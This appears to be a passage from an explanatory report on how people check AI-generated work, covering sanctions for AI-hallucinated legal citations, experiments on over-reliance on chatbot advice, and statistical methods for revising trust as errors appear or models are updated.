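| Error detection | Correct an AI-written note that contains planted errors | Errors found and corrected, by type |
| Clinical reconciliation | Fix a note with correct facts but the wrong emphasis or order | Reasons for the edits and agreement with a reference note |
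| Independent generation | Write a complete note without AI at regular intervals | Quality of the notes over time |
| Trust calibration | Decide whether to use, edit or override AI notes from easy and difficult visits | Agreement with experts, and confidence compared with errors caught |

The exercises would begin with obvious errors of a single type and become harder. Clinical reconciliation comes after error detection because a student must know what is medically important before judging whether a note emphasises it. For instance, a note could accurately record both chest pain and a sore knee but give most of its space to the knee. Raka and colleagues also want students to learn to write notes themselves before editing the AI's, since writing is how they learn to reason about a case.

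In the trust calibration exercise, trainees estimate how well they have reviewed a note, then see how many errors they caught. Suppose a trainee believes she found nine out of ten planted errors and learns that she found five. In ordinary work, she would probably never discover this. She would send out far more errors than she expected, even if she judged the AI's error rate perfectly. The same feedback might have helped the overconfident doctors who answered simulated patient messages.

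In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and guessed which one GPT-4o had written. Those who learned the answer after each pair became better at telling the texts apart and at judging their own ability. Reviewing an AI's draft is a related but different task, because the reviewer already knows that an AI wrote it and has to find its mistakes rather than recognise its style.

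Planted errors take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to write realistic ones, keep a record of them and make sure none ends up in a real patient's file. Trainees may also search harder in an exercise than on a normal working day, when most notes seem fine. They would then catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the exercise. Hiding a few test notes among routine exercises might give a more realistic estimate of how many errors they catch at work.

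Raka and colleagues call their framework preliminary and say that the skills, their order and the methods of assessment need testing. They suggest trials comparing trainees who receive the training with those who don't. Such trials should include kinds of error that did not appear in the exercises, since the letter-search experiments suggest that practice on one kind may not carry over to another.

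## Why do well-known failures still get through?

Lawyers still file court papers that cite cases an AI made up, more than three years after that failure became public. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and he now calls that hope naive.

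An invented court case should be among the easiest errors to stop, because anyone can search a legal database for it in about a minute and judges punish lawyers who don't. Yet at least one lawyer in recent rulings knew about the danger and had an office procedure for dealing with it, and the invented material still reached the court.

### What the case count shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 60% of them date from 2026, but the quarterly number fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases with just over five weeks left.

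The most recent figures will probably rise. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in spring 2026 Charlotin estimated 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The counts for the first two quarters are now well above that, presumably because he has added decisions he learned of later. Rulings also come after the filings they concern, sometimes by a year, so the count lags behind what lawyers are doing.

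Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't be used to calculate what share of errors are detected.

No one knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, either. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, from 462 to 376. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled over that period, the rate of cases per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by 59%. But if courts noticed 60% of fabrications in the first quarter and 40% in the third, the true number would have risen from 770 to 940.

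Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He may well be right about the models, but errors may also have become harder to notice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, has written that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

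### When everyone thinks someone else has checked

In July 2026, a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $1,500 over invented quotations in a brief. The ruling, *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, quoted in Reason, describes how the check failed. The lawyer added the quotations during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. She had verified every source in an earlier draft, but after a brief exchange she believed he had checked the additions himself.

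The judges held that the plan would have been wrong even if it had worked, because a lawyer has to read the cases he cites. They also saw a warning sign in the quotations, which made exactly the argument the lawyer wanted. One supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had found none of them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. The paralegal may have had no way to know that his earlier research hadn't turned them up, which is a practical reason for the person who did the research to do the checking.

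A Delaware case from November 2026 involved three lawyers, one of whom was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court's area who files papers for lawyers from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local counsel received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

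In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled that five lawyers violated the federal rule on signing court papers, because each had signed filings that cited fabricated or misrepresented authorities nobody had checked.

Five reviewers will miss an invented case every time if each assumes that another has checked for it. If they all checked independently and each missed it a third of the time, all five would miss it only about once in 240 times.

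These rulings are good evidence that divided responsibility lets some errors through, because they record who handled the draft and what each person did. But divided responsibility can't explain most cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which American lawyers had filed such material. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Some solo lawyers have assistants or work with other firms, but many have nobody to leave the checking to.

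Those figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because most American law practices are small. Every explanation drawn from court rulings has the same problem. To tell whether a circumstance causes lawyers to file work unchecked, researchers would need to know how common it is among lawyers who did check.

### Did the lawyers know?

Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. People who represent themselves may be even less likely to know this. They accounted for 160 American cases in the data she downloaded, more than lawyers did.

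Some lawyers cite invented cases again after someone has pointed out the mistake, and ignorance can't explain that. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite an invented case again and then, according to Scientific American, cited more at the end of the next sentence. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyer noticed six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had cited them kept adding more, even in a reply that admitted "a serious error", and the total reached 23.

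The California lawyer also knew. He told the court that his office required human verification of everything its AI produced.

Lawyers who say they didn't know AI could make such errors may be telling the truth, but their accounts need some caution because they are asking a judge for leniency. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have* (Belanger, 2025) describes reporters' review of 23 cases that ended in sanctions. In many of them, the judge noted that admitting the use of AI was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty.

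An experiment at Boston University tested whether knowing about a failure leads people to check for it. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then gave them both kinds of task. Scientific American reports that the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but not significantly more likely to check the maths. Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some said they had too little time. Ignorance therefore explains part of the problem, but people can also receive a specific warning and not act on it.

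### Do lawyers think their own tool is safe?

A lawyer might believe that ChatGPT invents cases but that a legal publisher's product does not. Vendors have encouraged this belief by claiming that their AI research tools eliminate or avoid hallucinations. Pfefferkorn cites a study in which some of her Stanford colleagues tested such tools and found high levels of hallucination in all of them, including products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal research companies.

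Such tools do appear in the cases. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, became suspicious of a brief partly because its file name contained the words "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. The judges then found three problematic citations, and the court-appointed lawyer admitted drafting with AI. The court removed him from the appeal and refused to pay him for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

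But most lawyers and self-represented litigants who get caught seem to have used ordinary chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A tool was named in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three.

Trust in a specialist tool could therefore explain only a minority of the cases where the tool is known. Even for those cases it is a guess, because using a legal product doesn't show what the lawyer believed about it. A better test would compare how often lawyers check drafts from legal products with how often they check drafts from general chatbots. The closest evidence of this kind of trust comes from the Boston students who trusted AI's maths despite the warning, though they made an exception for a task rather than a tool.

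### Following an answer instead of working it out

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose a more general explanation, cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator for a defined task while continuing to think about the problem.

Three experiments tested the idea with seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

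- Experiment 1 compared 238 people who had the chatbot with 121 who did not.
- Experiment 2 gave 485 people the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle.
- Experiment 3 gave 450 people the chatbot. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

In Experiments 2 and 3, everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison. People consulted the chatbot on roughly half of the puzzles. The columns on following advice cover only the puzzles where people consulted it, while the columns on correct answers cover all of the puzzles.

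| Experiment and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | – |
| 2: 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | – |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 45.5% |

In Experiment 1, people with the chatbot got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was set to be right, 25 percentage points more than people without it. When it was set to be wrong, they scored 14 percentage points lower than people without it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short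 intelligence test were less likely to.

The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. More than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a fairer measure, but it averages over all the puzzles, and people asked the chatbot for help on only about half of them. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, its wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

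Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following the advice may have been reasonable. In the first two experiments, nobody told participants that the chatbot might be rigged, and GPT-4o normally does well on short puzzles.

Experiment 3 comes closer to the lawyers' situation, because participants could find out that the chatbot made mistakes and had a reason to avoid them. Reward and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also made people slightly more likely to follow right advice, so participants became better at telling the two apart instead of just more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The 42.3% average includes early puzzles, before people had seen much feedback, so it may understate what they had learned by the end.

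There is no sign, however, that reward and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. When the chatbot was wrong, people without reward or feedback did about 12 points worse than on the puzzle they solved alone. Those with both did about 19 points worse, though the difference between these gaps could be chance. Reward and feedback also helped people solve puzzles without AI, which accounts for much of the improvement.

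Experiment 3 can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. But money seems to help by itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people rewarded for accuracy relied less on wrong AI advice and overrode it more often. Without rewards, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it, but were right only about a third as often.

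Cognitive surrender could explain why a lawyer files a draft unread, but so could several other things. Checking that a case exists is also easier than checking the answer to a puzzle, because the lawyer only has to search for the case, whereas people have to solve the puzzle.

### Time pressure and a run of good drafts

Time pressure is a common explanation, and the cases partly support it. The California lawyer said he had little time because he was in trial, and Delaware's local counsel got the brief at the last minute. The Boston students also mentioned the time limit.

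Experiment 2 is the best direct test, and it doesn't support the simplest version of the idea, that time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. A 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit. The limit also left them less time to use the chatbot, so the result may not apply to a lawyer who already has a complete draft and faces a filing deadline.

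Reading a case takes far longer than confirming that it exists, so lack of time explains misdescribed cases better than it explains nonexistent ones. Time pressure probably contributes to both, but the rulings don't record how many equally busy lawyers did the checks.

The evidence is thinnest for the idea that a long run of good drafts makes lawyers stop checking. The idea is plausible, since people in laboratory searches miss more targets when targets are rare, and testers rarely refused a dangerous command after approving 50 harmless ones. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who never discover an AI's errors have no reason to question it. But the rulings described here don't include the number of sound drafts a lawyer had received before the bad one. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice within seven puzzles, from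 a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, so people can over-rely on AI without a long run of good answers, though such a run could still make lawyers check less.

### The Tenth Circuit's rule

In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six states including Colorado and Kansas, adopted a rule on filings that use AI. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Penalties apply from the start of 2027.

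The proposed rule on checking court filings would add little to lawyers' existing duties. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings, but that some still don't check material prepared with AI, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

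The Tenth Circuit had also been using its existing powers. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it ordered a woman to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs behind her brief. It later fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases and referred her to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026).

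The rule adds a signed statement about a specific check, and penalties that affect the case itself. The judges may treat the affected argument as abandoned, remove the document from the record, or rule against the appeal. They may also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a similar requirement in that state's courts, where the penalties can also end a case.

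Heavier penalties could matter if lawyers expect to get away with an error. In the earlier citation example, a check costs $10, 2% of citations are bad and the check catches 95% of them. If the only loss is a $1,500 fine, the check is worth $28.50 when the court is certain to notice a bad citation, but only $5.70, less than it costs, when the court notices one in five. Losing the appeal adds to the loss, but much of that falls on the client, who may not know that the lawyer used AI.

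The certificate might also have helped in the California case, by prompting the lawyer to ask his paralegal whether she had finished the check. Or he might have signed it in good faith, believing she had. As Henderson describes it, the rule requires verification by a human, not necessarily the lawyer. A federal judge's order in the same circuit, the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, deals more directly with divided responsibility. It requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign, though it too lets another person do the review.

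Lawyers could come to sign the certificate out of habit, and nobody has yet tested whether it makes them check more. A drop in cases after January 2027 would be weak evidence that it does, because the count was already falling. Comparing the count with that in federal appeals courts that have no such rule would be more informative.

False quotations from real cases have become common, and searching for the case's name won't expose them, so the requirement to verify quotations is useful. But a lawyer can confirm that a case exists and that the quotations from it are accurate, and still misstate what the court decided, which someone can catch only by reading the case.

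## How should trust change when a new kind of failure appears?

In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware corrected a brief that contained AI fabrications, a day after the opposing side told the court that it included invented citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from the made-up sentences but still attributed the same ideas to real cases.

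The judge, Lori Will (2026), gives an example in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* The corrected brief still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that the financial interests of people who manage a company nearly always align with the company's. *Perconti* exists, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and the idea appears nowhere in it.

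A search for invented cases or quotations would not flag that sentence, and only someone who read *Perconti* would notice the error. Counsel instead assured the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Other lawyers have made similarly incomplete corrections. *Court Imposes $4,000 Sanction For 'Pervasive' Errors In Legal Filings* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a federal judge in Wisconsin fined a lawyer $500 for signing amended filings that still contained errors.

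False descriptions of real cases had been documented before January 2026. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that nine months earlier, the same Delaware court had found numerous citations in another filing that did not support the claims attached to them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas lists misrepresented authority separately from nonexistent quotations and citations. But the check that this brief went through did not account for false descriptions, and a failure that is new to a user's check does harm even when it is already on record.

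How far trust should fall depends on whether the error is of a kind the user already checks for, the error is the first of a kind nobody checked for, or the AI itself has changed.

### One more error of a known kind

Suppose an office checks the dates in its AI-drafted letters and expects 5% of the letters to contain a wrong one. Bayesian statistics, a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in, shows how much one more wrong date should change that estimate. A Beta distribution describes a belief about an unknown rate with two numbers, which work like counts of letters with and without a wrong date. Beta(1, 19) has an average of 1/20, or 5%, and is about as firm as a record of 20 checks that found one error.

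If the office checks ten more letters and finds one wrong date, it adds 1 to the first number and 9 to the second. The result is Beta(2, 28), with an average of 2/30, or 6.7%. The error rate in those ten letters is 10%, but even if the true rate is 5%, ten letters will contain at least one wrong date about 40% of the time. For an office with ten times as much experience, Beta(10, 190), the same result would raise the estimate only from 5% to 5.2%.

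The office should keep a separate count for each kind of error. In the next table, the same ten letters raise one estimate, lower another and leave the third unchanged.

| Kind of error | Estimate before | Errors found in ten letters | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 5% | 1 | 2/30 = 6.7% |
| Wrong name | 5% | 0 | 1/30 = 3.3% |
| Missing deadline | 5% | Nobody checked | 5% |

If errors in dates and names are independent, the chance that a letter contains neither kind of error is about 90% both before and after. The office should trust its AI a little less with dates and a little more with names.

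These counts are complete only if the check finds every error of its kind. If it finds only half, the true rate is about double the estimate. A revised estimate should change what a user does only if it crosses the threshold at which a check is worth doing. In the earlier legal example, checking a citation was worth doing as long as more than one in 950 was bad, so a lawyer who revised the rate from 2% to 3% would keep checking as before.

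### The first error of an unrecorded kind

Suppose the office finds a letter that cites a real company policy but misstates it. The last 200 letters passed every check, and the error log contains no misstated policies, but this doesn't show that such errors are rare, because nobody has ever checked for them.

But the checks covered only dates and names, so the log would look the same if 10% of the letters misstated a policy. Evidence supports one belief over another only if it is more likely under that belief, so the empty log supports neither. In practice, somebody might have noticed such an error while looking for something else. But if 20 of the 200 letters misstated a policy and the office had a 5% chance of noticing each one, it would still have missed all of them about 36% of the time.

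The office therefore has to check a random sample of old letters for the new error. The letter that revealed the problem should not count, since it was singled out for being wrong. If 30 sampled letters contain no misstated policy, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%, and 60 clean letters would lower that limit to about 5%. If three of the 30 are wrong, the best estimate is 10%, though anything from 2% to 27% is plausible. At 10%, about 20 of the 200 letters would be wrong, and it might be worth checking them all.

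In *Leiske*, the opposing lawyers did this work. Will describes a letter in which they listed the misdescriptions remaining in the corrected brief and reported similar citation problems in the plaintiffs' earlier filings.

Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) advises lawyers who find AI errors in their filings to tell the court promptly, file a completely correct version and explain how the mistake happened. Working out how it happened also shows what else to check. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI tool writes about cases without consulting them. If so, half of its quotations and 40% of its descriptions are false, compared with 1% and 2% if it does consult them.

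| | Before she finds an error | After one false quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool doesn't consult the cases | 10% | 85% |
| Chance that a given description is false | 6% | 34% |

One false quotation should make her doubt the descriptions too, because failing to consult the cases could cause errors in both. A misspelt client name is about as likely whether or not the tool consults the cases, so it shouldn't change her opinion of the descriptions. Given these illustrative numbers, deleting the quotation marks is a poor correction, because the false quotations were the best available evidence that the rest of the legal argument was unsound.

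### How many kinds are still missing from the log?

An error log can help estimate the chance that the next error will be of a new kind. Suppose a log has 40 errors, and six of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 6/40, or 15%.

This is because, whichever of the 40 errors had come last, it would have been new only if no other error in the log was of the same kind, and that is true of six of them.

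If one draft in five contains a single error and the rest contain none, about 3% of drafts will contain an error of a kind not in the log (0.2 × 0.15). A checklist based on the log would not cover these errors, so reviewers have good reason to do some general reading as well, even if it catches a smaller share of the known kinds of error than the checklist does.

The estimate depends on how finely the office sorts its errors. If it records "wrong month" and "wrong year" as different kinds, it will have more one-offs than if it records both as "wrong date". The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 40 errors. If the office sorted errors the same way for a year, a fall from 15% to 5% would be more informative than either number alone.

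A more serious limit is that the 15% covers only errors the office's reviewers can notice. False descriptions of cited cases could be the most common error in a law firm's briefs, but if nobody reads those cases, the log will contain none of these errors and the estimate will not change. To find them, someone has to review a few drafts far more thoroughly than usual.

### How people react to errors

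People lose trust after surprising errors, and they regain it slowly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues paid people to judge 60 answers from a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then learned whether they had won.

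Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide because it was between 45% and 85% when the AI was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only answers like these. Another group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and the second bet 5 cents. The second group also judged fewer answers correctly (78% versus 89%).

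Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows some of the results.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to the 40th question | Average bet after the 40th | Correct judgements after the 40th | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

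The small drop after one error could be chance. After five errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but their bets didn't recover, which cost them money. People won as much on a correct bet as they lost on a wrong one, so someone who was right 90% of the time would earn the most on average by always betting the full 10 cents.

By a simple count, they also seem to have stayed cautious for too long. By the 15th question, a third of the answers had been confidently wrong, but by the 60th the share was one in 12. Their caution may still have been reasonable, because five such errors in a row look like a sudden fault that could return. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because people could bet heavily that it was wrong. A low bet shows that someone was unsure whether the AI was right.

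The distrust spread beyond the kind of question that had caused it. In another version, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but made confident errors in only one of the two. Bets afterwards fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other kind. The trivia players studied by Kelly and colleagues also lowered their expectations in every topic after one bad round.

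Distrust does not spread everywhere, however. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser missed an invalid course, but the mistake was always caught before the schedule was final. Without AI, the adviser found it later by checking a rule book. Otherwise an AI found it, either because the adviser asked it to check or because it monitored the conversation automatically.

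Without AI, people's trust in the adviser averaged 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. The smaller gap could be due to chance. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake, and on two of three questions people trusted the adviser and AI less as a team.

The human adviser made these mistakes and the AI was always right, so the experiment does not show how people react when an AI fails. It is more relevant to someone who sends AI-checked work to a client, because the client may think less of that person for an error even if the AI caught it in time. The client has some reason to, since an adviser who needed correcting once may make another mistake when nobody is checking. Each participant saw only one conversation, so the study cannot show whether the adviser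 would have regained their trust.

Whether distrust spreads too far or not far enough depends on what the errors have in common. Dhuliawala's participants doubted answers that were no worse than before. The lawyer in *Leiske* kept defending statements of law that came from the same unverified source as the false quotations. Participants in the experiment learned the truth after every bet, so they could not miss the errors. People who draft with AI seldom get such feedback, so they probably distrust a new kind of failure too little more often than too much.

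### When the model changes

A record of old errors loses some of its value when the developer replaces the model. Users who keep counting as before may be misled, but starting again discards whatever is still true. A compromise is to multiply the old counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding new ones.

Suppose the office found 10 wrong dates in 200 letters from the old model and 3 in the first 20 from the new one.

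| Weight on the old record | Old record counts as | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in 200 | 13/220 = 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 4/40 = 10% |
| 0 | Nothing | 3/20 = 15% |

If the office gives each old letter a weight of 0.1, it still starts with an estimate of 5%, but 20 new letters count as much as the 200 old ones. No formula gives the right weight. If the rate were still 5%, three or more wrong dates in 20 letters would occur about 8% of the time, so these letters suggest that the rate has changed but don't establish it.

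The record of an earlier version may deserve more weight after a minor update than after a new generation. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Newer versions misjudged some documents that older versions had judged correctly, though minor updates could be more stable. In nearly every model family, the models also lost far more of their earlier correct judgements with one set of instructions than with another. An office that uses the same model for letters and for minutes may therefore need a different weight for each.

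Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Overall accuracy does not determine this share. If the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new model on 85, the new model might still be right on all 80 of the old successes, which makes compatibility 100%. But if all 15 of its errors are on cases the old model got right, it keeps only 65 of those 80 successes, and compatibility is 81%.

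The assembly-line game described earlier shows how the less compatible model could leave a user worse off. The table applies the game's payoffs to 100 invented cases and a player who knows exactly where the old model fails. The player gains 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
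| Right judgements accepted | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Wrong judgements accepted | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

The player keeps rejecting the 20 judgements that used to be wrong but are now right, and she accepts all 15 new errors. Once she has learned the new pattern, she earns 20 cents more per 100 cases than she did before the errors changed. If she first played 100 cases with her old habits, she would need another 1,500 to make up the $3.00 she lost.

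Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers over 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In the compatible version, an AI that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue ones, and the workers' earnings improved. In the incompatible version, the AI began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly, and workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate AI. Their results levelled off again after they adjusted.

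The game penalizes every new error heavily. Where errors do little harm, the more accurate model would usually be the better choice straight away. But someone drafting letters without the game's constant feedback could take much longer to notice the change.

An updated machine-learning model is not automatically compatible with the version it replaces. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions performed better overall, but their compatibility with the first ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates involve 25 times as much training data, and these were not language models, so the figures show what can happen more than what to expect. They also propose a training method that penalizes new errors. In their tests, it made models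 more compatible with little loss of accuracy, up to a point.

Users of commercial language models cannot choose how developers train them, and they may not be able to predict which answers will get worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies the negative flip rate, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. No signal the researchers tested predicted these losses in every setting.

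Even at a low rate, negative flips can make up much of a new model's errors. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 drafts right and the new one gets 940 right, with a compatibility of 97%. The new model then fails on 27 of the 900 drafts that the old one got right. Because the new model makes only 60 errors in total, 45% of them are on work that users had learned to trust.

### When warnings go out of date

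A warning about a model's failures can remain in use after those failures have become rare. Suppose an office tells its staff to check every date because 15% of AI-drafted letters contain a wrong one. The check takes one minute and catches 95% of wrong dates, each of which would take 30 minutes to correct later, so it saves an average of 4.3 minutes of correction per letter. If an update cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the check saves less than ten seconds per letter, and over 1,000 letters the office spends about 14 hours more on checking than it saves. Staff may also pay less attention to whatever the new model gets wrong.

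Some warnings about AI errors go out of date faster than others. In the results Hudon collected, fabrications nearly disappeared between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while omissions only halved. The comparison is rough, but a doctor trained on the older results would probably worry far too much about fabrications and only somewhat too much about omissions. Of the five maths warnings Stringham and colleagues could have given about GPT-3.5, at least four would have been out of date for GPT-4o.

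Raka and colleagues conclude that medical trainees should learn to recalibrate their trust as their tools change, instead of mastering the failures of one generation of tools. They expect that as AI scribes improve, teachers will have to worry less about trainees who trust the notes too much and more about those who distrust them by reflex. They compare this with programming, where people have moved from reading every suggested line towards checking whether the finished work does what it should.

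Bansal and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that users can learn each new set of failures. Developers may update a model too often for busy experts to keep retraining themselves, and a single update may change many cases. Users also need a description of the change that they can understand, which is often impossible to give.

The argument for teaching current patterns is that people can use them immediately, as the programmers in Braz's experiment did when told to look for security problems. Recalibration takes more work, because the user has to check samples, keep counts and notice when the model has changed. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who learn to recalibrate catch more errors in drafts. Even the exercises that Raka and colleagues propose use current patterns, such as notes from visits with several speakers or in languages other than English. Trainees need a starting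 estimate before they can recalibrate.

General training in AI risks is a poor substitute for either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 in November 2026 but did not order him to take a course, because he had already completed several and led training at the firm. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

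Teaching current patterns seems the better choice for errors that are common or dangerous now, provided that each warning includes the evidence staff need to decide when to drop it. From "In March, version 2 got the date wrong in 15 of 100 letters", staff can learn which model the warning describes and what to count when version 3 arrives, whereas "Check the dates" gives them no way to know when to stop checking. If 60 letters from version 3 contain no wrong dates, the error rate is probably below 5%, which may be enough to drop the check for routine letters but is far from enough for prescriptions.

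People who obey an out-of-date warning may also never find out that it is out of date. Someone who relies on a model too much will eventually run into some of its errors. But an accountant who stopped using AI for budget tables in 2023 because it got the sums wrong will have seen no AI-drafted tables since, so she can't know from experience whether it still makes that mistake. She could find out by having each new version draft a few tables she has already completed and comparing the results.
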